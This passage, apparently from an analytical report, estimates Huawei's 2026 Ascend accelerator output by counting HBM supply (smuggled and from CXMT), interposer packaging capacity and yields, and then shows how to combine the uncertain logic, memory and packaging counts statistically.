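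These figures rest on fairly small amounts of unexplained revenue. If Epoch applied its usual packaging yield, the 80,000 950DTs correspond to 12 million GB of smuggled memory, or $180 million. The 150,000 910Cs correspond to about $450 million. Several things other than smuggling could account for that much revenue, or change how much memory it represents.

Rising memory prices are the most obvious alternative explanation for higher revenue at CoAsia. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) report in the SemiAnalysis article *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that the average price of CXMT's memory rose by 63, 68 and 57 percent in three successive quarters to early 2026, which more than quadrupled it. If CoAsia also sells Samsung's ordinary memory, its revenue could have risen steeply without any extra HBM. Anyone comparing that revenue with a baseline from before the price rise would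 then mistake ordinary sales for smuggling.

The assumed price of HBM is also doubtful. Epoch AI calls $15 per GB very conservative when it estimates what a much larger smuggling operation would cost. A low price keeps that cost estimate cautious, but it raises the estimate of memory here, because revenue is divided by price. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, from October 2026, cites people familiar with the trade who say that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times more. If the distributors received $45 per GB, the estimate would fall from enough memory for 80,000 950DTs to enough for 27,000. The reduction would be smaller if middlemen kept most of the markup.

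Adding CoAsia's and Faraday's excess revenue could also count the same stacks twice. Epoch describes the companies as two distributors, but in SemiAnalysis' account one sells to the other, so the same stack would appear in both companies' revenue.

It is also unclear from the revenue what kind of memory was sold. Epoch assumes that the smuggled stacks were HBM3 or HBM3E, newer generations that suit the 950DT, whereas SemiAnalysis described the CoAsia route as carrying HBM2E. If the 2026 flow is also HBM2E, it would be enough for about 60,000 910Cs instead of 80,000 950DTs.

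The method can also miss smuggling. By September 2025 Patel and colleagues believed that publicity had closed the CoAsia route, because revenue had returned to normal, but they warned that other routes might exist. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues reported, from conversations with people in the industry, that some Chinese companies were still buying HBM3 through foreign offices or partners in third countries, sometimes inside partly assembled modules. Those purchases would not show up in revenue at two Taiwanese-linked distributors.

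There is much better evidence that smuggling happens than there is about its scale. Epoch AI calls its estimate highly speculative and asks readers to treat it as a scenario.

### How DRAM wafers become stacks

For domestic HBM, analysts can make a calculation like the one for logic dies, but with an extra manufacturing step. A memory maker prints DRAM dies on a wafer, then etches tiny vertical holes through them and fills the holes with metal. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry power and data up the stack. The maker tests the dies, thins them and bonds eight or twelve of them on top of a base die that connects the stack to the accelerator. The number of stacks made in a year is:

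**S = M × g × f × k ÷ n**

M is the number of wafers started for HBM, g is the number of gross DRAM dies per wafer, and n is the number of DRAM layers in a stack. The DRAM yield f is the share of dies that pass the test, and the stacking yield k is the share of stacks that work after bonding.

HBM dies are larger than ordinary memory dies of the same capacity because the TSVs take up space. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) gives a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre for SK Hynix's HBM3, compared with 0.296 for its ordinary DDR4 memory. At the HBM3 density, a 16-gigabit die covers 100 mm² and a 24-gigabit die 150 mm². The formula for gross dies per wafer gives about 610 of the smaller dies or 400 of the larger. The 96 GB 950DT uses eight-layer, 24 GB stacks, which need 24-gigabit dies, so the 500 dies per wafer in the examples below may be a little high for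 that model.

Testing dies before stacking them is essential when yields are low. If 35 percent of dies worked and the maker stacked them untested, only about 1 in 4,400 eight-die stacks would have all their dies working. Testing lets the maker discard faulty dies without losing good ones stacked with them.

Stacking yield falls as stacks get taller, because each added bond can fail. In a simple example from Patel, Xie and Bennett, each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time and 92 percent of eight-layer stacks work. At that rate, 89 percent of twelve-layer stacks would work. Real losses are higher, because small misalignments that are harmless in one layer add up over several. If 70 percent of eight-layer stacks work, the implied success rate per bond is about 95.6 percent, and only 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks would work at that rate.

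The table shows how much the yields matter. Every row assumes 15,000 HBM wafers a month, 500 dies per wafer and eight layers per stack, enough for 11.25 million stacks a year if nothing failed.

| Case | DRAM yield | Stacking yield | Overall yield | Stacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low example | 40% | 50% | 20% | 2.3 million |
| Wang and colleagues' model of CXMT | 35% | 70% | 25% | 2.8 million |
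| High example | 70% | 80% | 56% | 6.3 million |
| SK Hynix, according to Reuters | not given | not given | about 70% | 7.9 million |

Wang and colleagues' yields are for eight-layer HBM3, and they expect lower yields for twelve layers or for HBM3E. Reuters' sources put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20 to 30 percent, which is close to the modelled figure. As with Huawei's logic dies, it is not entirely clear what the reported yield covers. If it covers only the DRAM dies, a stacking yield of 70 percent would reduce the overall yield to between 14 and 21 percent.

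### How much can CXMT and XMC make?

CXMT's total DRAM capacity is a poor guide to its HBM output. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to start about 350,000 DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2026, but only about 30,000 of them for HBM. A year earlier, HBM accounted for about 5,000 of 265,000. The switch from ordinary DRAM to HBM is limited mainly by the equipment for making TSVs, so the relevant capacity is the number of wafers those tools can process.

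CXMT also has a commercial reason to keep making ordinary DRAM, because a wafer yields more than three times as many bits of it as of HBM, and it currently earns CXMT a higher margin. Wang and colleagues' forecast of 30,000 wafers allows for government pressure to make more HBM anyway. The forecast is therefore partly a guess about Chinese policy, and so is any estimate that uses it, including Epoch AI's.

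Earlier forecasts of CXMT's progress were too optimistic. In August 2025 Patel and colleagues expected its TSV capacity to match that of Micron, the American memory maker, by the end of the year. In the later article, Wang and colleagues put CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafer supply for 2025 at about 1 percent. Some of the difference may arise because capacity depends on the tools CXMT had installed, while supply depends on how many wafers it ran through them.

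CXMT listed its shares in Shanghai on 27 July 2026, and its listing documents give outsiders their first audited evidence. Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in the prospectus, which allots about 70 percent of the planned proceeds to upgrading wafer lines and DRAM technology and the rest to research. However, the sale raised 57.9 billion yuan, compared with the 29.5 billion CXMT had planned to spend, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*, so the company could pay for HBM lines that the prospectus doesn't mention.

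CXMT's accounts also give a rough ceiling on its past HBM output. The company had revenue of about $8.6 billion in 2025, roughly 99 percent from ordinary DDR and LPDDR memory. If the remaining 1 percent was all HBM, sold at $15 per GB, CXMT sold about 360,000 stacks of 16 GB. After packaging losses, those would make about 36,000 910Cs. The ceiling is loose because the 99 percent is a rounded figure and free samples wouldn't appear in revenue. But it rules out a large hidden supply of Chinese HBM in 2025, unless CXMT was giving it away or selling it very cheaply.

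For 2026, Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million stacks from CXMT, while the Substrate newsletter forecast about 7 million. At an overall yield of 25 percent, a wafer with 500 dies gives about 16 stacks, so CXMT would need to start about 11,000 wafers a month to make 2 million stacks and 37,000 a month to make 7 million. The higher rate, which CXMT would have to sustain all year, is more than Wang and colleagues expect it to reach in December. To make 7 million stacks from 15,000 wafers a month, CXMT would need an overall yield of 62 percent, not far below SK Hynix's. In October, Reuters reported a yield less than half of 62 percent, so the lower forecast is much more believable.

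Even if 2 million stacks were made in 2026, not all of them would end up in accelerators that year. With Epoch's five-month lag, accelerators made in 2026 use memory wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT's HBM wafer starts rose steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 a month during 2026, it started about 86,000 wafers from January to July. The last five months of 2025 add at most 25,000. Rounded to 100,000 wafers, that supply would yield 1.5 million stacks, assuming 500 dies per wafer and Wang and colleagues' yields.

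Epoch AI assigns Huawei 75 percent of CXMT's stacks and adds a tenth as many from XMC, all of which go to Huawei. That would give Huawei 1.3 million stacks, enough for 260,000 950DTs at four stacks each and an 80 percent packaging yield. This simple estimate is close to the median of 240,000 from Epoch's own model. With 400 dies per wafer instead of 500, the simple estimate falls to 208,000.

XMC accounts for about 28,000 of Epoch's 240,000. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that XMC has been building a 3,000-wafer-a-month HBM line since February 2024, but that nobody has confirmed any production. Two other Chinese memory makers, Fujian Jinhua and SwaySure, seem even less likely to add to the supply soon, because Jinhua hasn't shown that it can make HBM and SwaySure is still building its factory.

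Huawei's 75 percent share of CXMT's output is also uncertain. Asianet Newsable reports that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, have been testing CXMT's HBM3E. They would compete with Huawei for the same stacks. If Huawei gets only half of CXMT's output, Epoch's figure falls from 240,000 to about 170,000.

Reports from late 2026 suggest that Epoch's figure is too high for a more basic reason, which is that CXMT was not yet making HBM in volume. Wang and colleagues thought in June that CXMT was still struggling to supply eight-layer HBM3 reliably and might skip to HBM3E. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* then reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. At the end of October, Reuters' sources expected limited production to begin within two months, which would be too late for most accelerators finished in 2026. Tom's Hardware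 concluded after CXMT's third-quarter results that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume, and an analyst at Counterpoint, a market research firm, called CXMT's HBM "unproven at scale".

CXMT may still have supplied Huawei with HBM3 during the year. It has sent Huawei samples, and Huawei doesn't disclose who makes the memory it sells under its own name. But Epoch's 240,000 950DTs require 1.2 million working stacks, and it is hard to see how CXMT could have supplied that many while it was still sending out samples of one generation and struggling to make the other.

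CXMT is building a plant in Shanghai to stack HBM, which may make the count easier in 2027. The plant is due to be finished by the end of 2026 and will have capacity for about 30,000 "units" a month, according to Tom's Hardware. If a unit is a wafer, its capacity matches Wang and colleagues' forecast of 30,000 HBM wafers a month. If a unit is a finished stack, a full year's output would supply only about 72,000 950DTs.

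### The accelerator that needs no HBM

Epoch AI expects half of the Ascends in 2026 to be 950PRs. Huawei calls the chip's memory HBM, while Epoch thinks it is closer to LPDDR, and the disagreement has continued since the chip went on sale. Tom's Hardware reports that the Atlas 350, a Huawei card built on the 950PR and launched in March 2026, carries 112 GB of HBM, but it may be repeating Huawei's name for the memory.

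The quantities favour Epoch's reading. At 128 GB each and an 80 percent packaging yield, 750,000 units of the 950PR would use 120 million GB of memory. All of Huawei's other accelerators in Epoch's forecast use about 107 million GB of HBM, including foreign stock and smuggled memory. If the 950PR used true HBM, Huawei would need a second supply larger than that total, at a time when CXMT was making very little HBM. The 950PR was already in volume production in the first quarter of 2026, and by then CXMT could supply LPDDR in large amounts.

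Epoch also considers a possibility between the two, in which CXMT made a custom, nonstandard memory for Huawei. If that memory consists of stacked dies, making it could use some of the same equipment as HBM, and each 950PR would then reduce the memory supply for the 950DT. A teardown of a 950PR could identify the memory.

If the 950PR has no HBM, s in the output formula is zero and the HBM supply can't limit how many Huawei makes. Production would still require dies, packaging and another kind of memory.

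LPDDR supply is unlikely to limit 950PR production. A year's 950PRs need 120 million GB, which would take about 60,000 wafers at the density of SK Hynix's DDR4, assuming 85 percent of dies work and a tenth of each wafer is lost at the edge. CXMT was starting around 265,000 DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2025, so 60,000 wafers is about a week of its output. Other customers want LPDDR too, and prices are high, but Huawei's needs are small by comparison.

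Patel and colleagues had dismissed this option in September 2025 because they thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading AI models. Huawei addressed that limitation by designing the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Generating the reply needs much more traffic, so Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles that stage. The 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB per second, compared with 4 TB per second for the 950DT.

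Huawei could make more accelerators of this kind if HBM stays scarce. Its published roadmap through 2029 shows no plan to do so, but Epoch AI notes that roadmaps change when memory is short. In that case, an analyst who counts only HBM could report that Ascend output was falling when it was rising.

### Huawei's 2026 output by memory source

Epoch AI adds up the sources to reach its median forecast of 1.5 million Ascends. The table also converts these chips to H100-equivalents, which express computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s. Based on its specifications, each Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, and Epoch's total of 880,000 H100-equivalents implies about 0.8 for each 910C.

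| Accelerator | Source of memory | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably LPDDR-like, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 | Reported shipping plan |
| 910C | Foreign stock, including stacks saved by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 | Subtraction and distributors' revenue |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 | Wafer starts and yields |
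| 950DT | Smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 | Distributors' revenue |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | |

The 430,000 910Cs are the 280,000 left by the subtraction plus the 150,000 from memory smuggled in 2025. Epoch assumes that Huawei used the smuggled memory in that year's 910Cs, leaving an equal amount of older stock for 2026. Foreign HBM goes into a third of the accelerators but accounts for 43 percent of the computing power, because the 910C is the most powerful of the three models. When the foreign stock runs out, Huawei's computing output will fall by a larger percentage than its unit output, unless better chips or more domestic HBM replace it.

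Only half of the 1.5 million comes from counting HBM. The other half, 750,000 950PRs, comes from a Tom's Hardware report on Huawei's shipment plans, so it depends on whether the plan was realistic and whether Huawei can carry it out.

Several of these estimates assume the same packaging yield, so their errors don't cancel out. If the yield is 70 percent instead of 80, the same HBM supply is enough for about 560,000 accelerators instead of 750,000. If it is 90 percent, the supply is enough for about 940,000. The 910C estimate changes most, because packaging yield affects both how much of its HBM stock Huawei has already used and how many accelerators it can make from the rest.

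## What does packaging capacity add to the count?

Every Ascend has to pass through a packaging line, wherever its dies and memory came from. TSMC's dies, SMIC's dies, Samsung's stockpiled stacks and CXMT's new ones all end up there, so a count of packages would include stored and smuggled parts that the other two counts can miss. In the output formula, P is the number of packages the lines can start:

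**P = V × r**

If the lines process V interposer wafers a year and each wafer supplies r packages, the total number of packages is P = V × r. Multiplying P by the packaging yield, y, gives the number of finished accelerators. A line that processes 5,000 wafers a month, gets 16 packages from each and loses a fifth of the packages would finish 768,000 accelerators a year.

Analysts have estimated all three inputs for TSMC. For Huawei's suppliers, r can be roughly calculated from the size of the parts, and there are a few rough estimates of y, but V is almost unknown.

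### Packages per wafer

An interposer has to be large enough for everything that sits on it. Epoch AI lays out an accelerator's dies, allows 11 by 11 mm for each HBM stack, estimates the interposer's dimensions and counts how many interposers would fit on a 300 mm wafer. A 910C's two dies and eight stacks together cover about 2,300 mm², but the interposer also needs gaps and margins, and its shape affects how well it fits on a round wafer.

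The worked example below assumes that a 910C die measures 21 by 32 mm, with two memory stacks along each long side and 1 mm between neighbouring parts and around the edge. One die and its four stacks then need an interposer of 47 by 34 mm. If the 910C has two such interposers, a wafer supplies 16 packages. If both dies and all eight stacks share a single interposer of 47 by 67 mm, a wafer supplies 14. The counts come from fitting a grid of rectangles into a circle 294 mm across, because the approximation used earlier for logic dies is too rough for pieces this large.

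| Layout | Interposer | Interposers per wafer | Packages per wafer | Packages per wafer after interposer faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, two interposers | 47 × 34 mm | 32 | 16 | 13 |
| 910C, one interposer | 47 × 67 mm | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| 910C, two interposers with room for a data-moving die on each | 47 × 46 mm | 22 | 11 | 8 |
| 950DT, one interposer | 67 × 25 mm | 28 | 28 | 22 |

Large interposers waste more of the wafer. The 32 small interposers cover 75 percent of the usable area, while the 14 large ones cover 65 percent. SemiAnalysis, in its report on the annual packaging conference ECTC, describes this as a growing problem for the industry as accelerators get bigger.

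The last column allows for flaws in the interposer itself, using the Murphy model and Watson and colleagues' assumptions about interposer defects. On those assumptions, 79 percent of the small 910C interposers would work, compared with 64 percent of the large interposers. Watson and colleagues add that real yields are probably higher, because only big flaws can break such coarse wiring. Epoch AI's figures for TSMC also suggest smaller losses, of at most a few percent, if the packaging yields include faulty interposers.

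The biggest uncertainty in r is what else the package contains. Each of the 910C's interposers may also carry a data-moving die, like the one Tom's Hardware lists in the original Ascend 910. Adding a 12 mm strip to each interposer for that die would cut the count from 16 packages per wafer to 11, a larger change than switching between one interposer and two.

### Does the 910C have one interposer or two?

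Public evidence suggests that the 910C has two silicon interposers, but that evidence is second-hand. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C Takes on NVIDIA as China’s AI Race Heats Up* (2025) relays a Wccftech article that cites the analyst Lennart Heim. In that account, the interposers are joined through the organic substrate, the board-like base of the package. This design is simpler than Nvidia's and would let Huawei reuse much of the 910B's packaging, since a 910B has one die and four memory stacks. It would also mean that an interposer wafer supplies twice as many 910Bs as 910Cs.

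A teardown could answer the question. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had received a 910C and completed initial analyses of its components, but it released the results only to subscribers. It had already analysed the 910B's packaging in 2024.

Whether a package uses one large interposer or two small ones matters less for r than for yield. If every interposer is good, using two small ones gives 14 percent more packages per wafer. With the interposer faults that Watson and colleagues assume, the advantage grows to about 40 percent, because each flaw wastes less silicon.

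Later Ascends may need a different calculation. TrendForce describes a Huawei patent, possibly for a rumoured accelerator with four logic dies, that appears to use small bridges between neighbouring dies instead of a full silicon interposer. TSMC uses a similar approach in CoWoS-L, the newer version of its packaging. If Huawei adopted bridges, the number of full-size interposers per wafer would no longer measure packaging output.

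Epoch AI believes the 950PR's memory is ordinary DRAM placed away from the logic dies. If so, the memory takes up no space on an interposer, and a line could package more 950PRs than 950DTs from the same number of wafers.

### Why packaging yield matters twice

The dies and memory in a failed package are usually lost, so packaging yield affects both how many accelerators a line can finish and how many parts it uses to make them.

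If every attachment succeeds 99 percent of the time, the chance that all ten main parts of a 910C attach successfully is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90 percent. Watson and colleagues make the same assumption for a 12-part package and get a yield of 88.6 percent, which falls to 78.6 percent when they double the number of parts. They also assume that the manufacturer tests the package only after full assembly and that a failure there loses every part.

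A 75 percent yield for a ten-part package implies that each attachment succeeds 97.2 percent of the time, while a 95 percent yield implies 99.5 percent. A small difference in the reliability of each attachment therefore makes a large difference in output. At 97.2 percent per attachment, 84 percent of 950DTs would survive packaging, because each has only six main parts. Epoch AI uses one packaging yield for all Ascends, which probably undercounts the smaller models relative to the 910C.

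Two interposers might also reduce the losses if Huawei tests each half of the 910C before joining them. If every attachment succeeds 99 percent of the time, including attaching each half to the substrate, about 93 percent of the parts would end up in working packages, compared with 89 percent if Huawei tested only the finished package.

The next table shows the parts needed for a million working 910Cs at different packaging yields.

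| Packaging yield | Packages started | Logic dies used | HBM stacks used | HBM stacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.33 million | 2.7 million | 10.7 million | 2.7 million |
| 80% | 1.25 million | 2.5 million | 10.0 million | 2.0 million |
| 90% | 1.11 million | 2.2 million | 8.9 million | 0.9 million |
| 95% | 1.05 million | 2.1 million | 8.4 million | 0.4 million |

Raising the packaging yield from 75 to 95 percent would save 2.2 million stacks, more than the 2 million that Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in 2026. A company short of HBM could therefore make more accelerators by improving its packaging, without getting more memory. An analyst who looks only at memory supply could miss that increase.

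### Published packaging yields

Epoch AI estimates the yield of CoWoS-S, the version with a full silicon interposer, at 95 to 99 percent. Nvidia's older Hopper accelerators and Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips use this version. CoWoS-L, which TSMC introduced for Nvidia's two-die Blackwell accelerators, started with lower yields. A change to one of the masks, the templates for printing circuit patterns, fixed the main problem by late 2024, and yields kept improving in 2025. Epoch still assumes a lower yield for CoWoS-L than for CoWoS-S because CoWoS-L is newer and more complicated.

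Reported yields for Chinese lines are much lower. The 75 percent that CSIS reported in early 2025 seems to be the only published figure for the 910C, since Epoch AI's 80 percent is an assumption. Patel and colleagues also assume lower packaging yields than those of ASE and Amkor, two large packaging contractors, but they don't give a number.

The 75 percent figure is too old to be a good guide to late 2026. Huawei's packagers have had more than a year to fix early problems, and TSMC fixed the worst problems with CoWoS-L in less time. But a higher yield on the 910C may not carry over to its successors. Epoch AI expects most of the fourfold performance gain that Huawei plans between the 950 and the 970, due in 2028, to come from larger dies, more dies per package or both. If a line successfully packages 80 percent of accelerators with ten parts, the same success rate per attachment gives 64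 percent for accelerators with twenty.

### Who packages Ascends, and how many could they make?

It isn't publicly clear which company packages most Ascends. SMIC makes logic dies for them, but these are easy to ship to another company for packaging. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei wants to own packaging as well as logic and memory production, but that goal doesn't show how much it can package. There seems to be no public figure for the number of interposer wafers that Huawei's own sites or SMIC can process for Ascends.

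Epoch AI credits JCET, Tongfu and Huatian with building China's strength in packaging through decades of work for foreign and domestic chip companies. That experience makes them plausible suppliers of Ascend packaging, but it is mostly in ordinary packaging and doesn't show that they do this work. Patel and colleagues report that JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to make through-silicon vias and stack memory dies for CXMT. New equipment at either firm could therefore be for HBM, and counting it all as accelerator packaging would overstate P. There seems to be no public figure for either firm's Ascend packaging capacity.

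SJ Semiconductor (盛合晶微) is the best documented candidate. *半导体材料跟踪点评* (陈 and 陈, 2025), a stockbroker's note on packaging materials, cites an April 2024 announcement from the industrial zone in Jiangyin where the company has its factory. At full production, two projects there would let the company do multi-chip packaging for 16,000 wafers a month, or 192,000 a year. That is a little under a quarter of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025. The same announcement gives 80,000 wafers a month for bumping, which adds tiny metal contacts to wafers before assembly. Using the bumping figure as the packaging capacity would overstate that capacity fivefold.

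The 16,000 figure is planned capacity, so it can't be used as throughput, but it gives a sense of scale. At an 80 percent yield, Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 requires about 1.9 million package starts. At 16 packages per wafer for the 910C and 28 for both versions of the 950, Huawei would need about 81,000 interposer wafers over the year, or 6,800 a month. At the lowest packages-per-wafer values in the table, it would need about 10,700 a month. SJ Semiconductor's planned capacity would be enough in either case, so packaging is unlikely to limit Huawei's 2026 output if construction is finished on time and other customers leave most of the capacity to Huawei.

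The same plan gives an upper bound of 1.2 to 2.5 million 910Cs a year, depending on whether a wafer supplies 8 or 16 packages. This range covers only one company, so the bound for Huawei as a whole would be higher.

Company accounts may eventually replace the plan with a measure of output. 盛合晶微's shares began trading on Shanghai's STAR Market on 21 April 2026, according to its listing notice, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026). It must now report regularly, starting with its unaudited first-half report, *2026 年半年度报告* (2026). *核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (陈 and 李, 2025), a broker's summary of the earlier prospectus, calls the company a world-class advanced packager, but that praise is little evidence of volume. If the accounts reported revenue from multi-chip packaging alone, an analyst could divide it by a price per wafer to estimate output, as Epoch AI does for TSMC's logic wafers.

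Epoch AI uses a price of $12,000 per wafer for CoWoS-S. At that price, packaging the 81,000 wafers for Huawei's forecast output would bring in nearly $1 billion a year. A listed company earning that much from this work would probably show a visible jump in revenue, even if it didn't name the customer. Chinese prices may differ, and packaging at Huawei's own sites wouldn't appear in another company's revenue.

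### What do bonding-tool sales show?

Sales of packaging equipment are another way to look for hidden capacity. Epoch AI tracks Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market in hybrid bonders, machines that join dies directly through copper pads without solder. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Besi's total orders reached a record €250 million that quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier, and its unit orders for hybrid bonders more than doubled again in the first quarter of 2026.

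These figures are poor evidence about current Ascends. Huawei is stacking logic dies first in phone processors, starting in 2026, and doesn't plan to do so in an Ascend until 2030. YMTC, a Chinese maker of storage chips, already uses hybrid bonding in its products. Besi's China share also covers all of its equipment and Chinese customers, while the order figures are worldwide. The rise suggests that Chinese companies are investing in advanced packaging, but it can't be converted into interposer wafers a month.

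Other suppliers are harder to follow. EV Group, which makes machines for bonding whole wafers together, is privately owned and publishes no financial results. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura, which unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026, could also replace some imports without appearing in foreign sales data.

### How much is the packaging count worth?

Packaging is the closest of the three streams to the finished accelerator, starting only about two months before a chip's sale. An Ascend's logic wafer may start eight months before the package is finished. An analyst who knew how many packages a line started in October could therefore make a good estimate of output by the end of the year. A company also cannot save unused packaging capacity for later, as it can dies and HBM stacks, so there is no hidden stock from earlier periods to account for.

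The number of starts is hard to find. There is little official record of tool purchases because export controls cover only some of the tools. Of those Epoch AI lists as needed for stacking dies, the United States restricts deposition equipment for through-silicon vias and some etching machines, but wafer bonders, dicing saws and inspection tools are largely unrestricted. Silicon interposers need many of the same steps, so Chinese firms can probably buy much of what they need without a licence.

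Because tools are easy to get, packaging capacity can also grow relatively quickly if more memory arrives. Today's capacity would then be a weak limit on next year's output. If Huawei obtained far more smuggled HBM than Epoch AI estimates, a shortage of packaging would probably delay the extra accelerators but not prevent them.

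## When do three counts give a tighter answer than one?

The logic, memory and packaging counts each estimate how many accelerators a company finishes in a year. Three estimates help if each one measures actual output and their errors have different causes. The benefit also depends on how uncertain each count is.

We can express the uncertainty as a factor. If an estimate is good to "a factor of 1.5 either way", there is a 90 percent chance that the true value lies between the estimate divided by 1.5 and the estimate times 1.5.

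### Errors within one count

Suppose SMIC starts 45,000 advanced wafers a month, 15 percent of them carry 910C dies, 77 dies fit on each wafer, and a quarter of the dies work. With two dies per accelerator and a packaging yield of 80 percent, Huawei would finish about 620,000 910Cs a year. The ranges in the table are illustrative.

| Input | Assumed value | Range, either way | Share of the total error | Range of the result if this input were exact |
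|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wafers for Ascend | 15% | 2 | 64% | 1.7 |
| Die yield | 25% | 1.6 | 29% | 2.1 |
| SMIC's wafer starts | 45,000 a month | 1.2 | 4% | 2.3 |
| Packaging yield | 80% | 1.13 | 2% | 2.4 |
| Gross dies per wafer | 77 | 1.03 | 0.1% | 2.4 |

Multiplying the five factors together would give a range of 4.5 either way, or 140,000 to 2.8 million accelerators. That is too pessimistic. For the true value to reach either end, all five inputs would have to be at the edge of their ranges in the same direction, and if the errors are unrelated the chance of that is about one in three million. Usually some errors offset others. The combined factor F follows from the individual factors f by adding the squares of their logarithms:

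**(ln F)² = (ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + … + (ln f₅)²**

This gives 2.4 either way, or 260,000 to 1.5 million accelerators.

NIST, the American agency for measurement standards, publishes a similar rule for products. If the errors are uncorrelated, the squares of the inputs' relative errors add up to the square of the product's relative error. NIST explains that the general law behind this rule is a first-order approximation. It works well for errors of a few percent and badly for an input that could be off by a factor of two. Taking logarithms avoids the problem because it turns the product into a sum, so the squares of the errors in the logarithms add exactly.

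Squaring the errors makes the largest one dominate. If the analyst learned exactly how many wafers SMIC gives to Ascend, the range would shrink from 2.4 to 1.7. Learning SMIC's total capacity exactly would shrink it only to 2.3, even though analysts publish far more about capacity than about Ascend's share of it.

The factor of 1.2 for capacity is optimistic, since it covers only 37,500 to 54,000 wafers a month, and CSIS put SMIC's 7 nm production at 20,000 in early 2025. A range of 20,000 to 45,000 is a factor of 1.5 on either side of 30,000. Using it would lower the central estimate by a third and widen the range of the result from a factor of 2.4 to 2.6.

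The errors in share and yield may also be correlated, because Patel and colleagues attribute Ascend's low share of SMIC's wafers to poor yield. If yield is better than the analyst thinks, share is probably higher too, and both errors make the estimate too low. With a correlation of 0.5, the range grows from 2.4 to 2.8.

Wafer-to-wafer variation in the number of working dies averages out over a large production run. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* shows the spread in the number of working chips widening as a run grows, but that spread grows more slowly than the total. If the number of good dies per wafer varies by a third, and each wafer varies independently, the total from 50,000 wafers varies by only about 0.15 percent. The error that matters for a year's output is the error in the average yield, because it is the same for every wafer and doesn't shrink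 with volume.

### Monte Carlo simulation

The formula works only for products. Real estimates also contain sums (two sources of memory), subtractions (the HBM that Huawei had left from its stock) and the minimum of several limits. Monte Carlo simulation can handle all of these. The analyst gives each input a range of possible values with a probability for each, and a computer then repeats three steps thousands of times:

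1. Draw a value for every input at random, according to its probabilities.
2. Calculate the output from those values.
3. Record the result.

Sorting the results gives the range. Epoch AI uses 10,000 draws for its estimates of the components in American accelerators and reports the 5th and 95th percentiles, so 500 results lie below the range and 500 above it.

A simulation also lets the analyst use more realistic inputs. For example, the analyst can cap the distribution for packaging yield at 100 percent, which rules out a true yield 1.13 times an estimate of 97 percent. NIST recommends describing each input with a full probability distribution where possible and accounting for correlations between inputs. In a simulation of all three streams, that means drawing the packaging yield once and using the same value for logic, memory and packaging. Drawing it separately for each would treat one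 unknown as three independent ones, so the errors would seem to cancel.

Running more draws does not improve the inputs. If SMIC starts 20,000 wafers a month and the analyst has entered a range of 37,500 to 54,000, more draws will only produce a smoother distribution based on the wrong range.

### When the counts are capacities

If the three figures describe how much a company could make, only the smallest limits output. Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 is an extreme example, with enough logic dies for more than 5 million 910Cs but enough Chinese HBM for at most 300,000. A better estimate of the logic supply would have changed the limit only if the original had been too high by a factor of about 17.

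Other analysts thought logic was much scarcer. According to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, JP Morgan expected Chinese factories to supply Huawei with 800,000 to 850,000 dies of about 700 mm² in 2026. At two dies each and a packaging yield of 80 percent, these would make about 330,000 910Cs, close to Patel and colleagues' limit based on memory supply. On JP Morgan's figures, an analyst would have to track both logic and memory. HBM is still the likelier limit, because Huawei can also use stored dies and has since moved to smaller ones, but how much tighter it is than logic depends heavily on which logic estimate is right.

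A second count adds information when the two limits are close together. Suppose the dies and the memory would each allow 1 million accelerators, each estimate has a 90 percent range of 500,000 to 2 million, and their errors are unrelated. The company can make more than 1 million only if both estimates are too low, which has a one in four chance. The median estimate for the lower of the two limits is therefore about 790,000, and its 90 percent range narrows to 440,000 to 1.4 million. Analysts often take the smaller of the two central estimates, which tends to put the limit too high when the two are similar.

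All of this narrows the limit on output, not the estimate of output itself.

### When the counts measure the same output

The gain is larger if each count measures parts that the company actually used. Each is then a separate estimate of the same number, and the analyst can average them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The appropriate weight for each count is 1 ÷ (ln f)², and the combined range follows from adding the weights:

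**1 ÷ (ln F)² = 1 ÷ (ln f₁)² + 1 ÷ (ln f₂)² + 1 ÷ (ln f₃)²**

If the logic count is uncertain by a factor of 2.4 either way, the memory count by 1.65 and the packaging count by 1.5, combining them reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.35. For example, if the logic count gave 1.2 million accelerators, memory 800,000 and packaging 900,000, the weighted average (taken on the logarithms) would be about 890,000, with a range of 660,000 to 1.2 million.

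Logic contributes little here. Packaging has more than half of the weight and logic about a ninth, so leaving logic out would widen the combined range only from 1.35 to 1.37. Knowing the exact Ascend share would cut the logic range to 1.7 and the combined range to 1.31.

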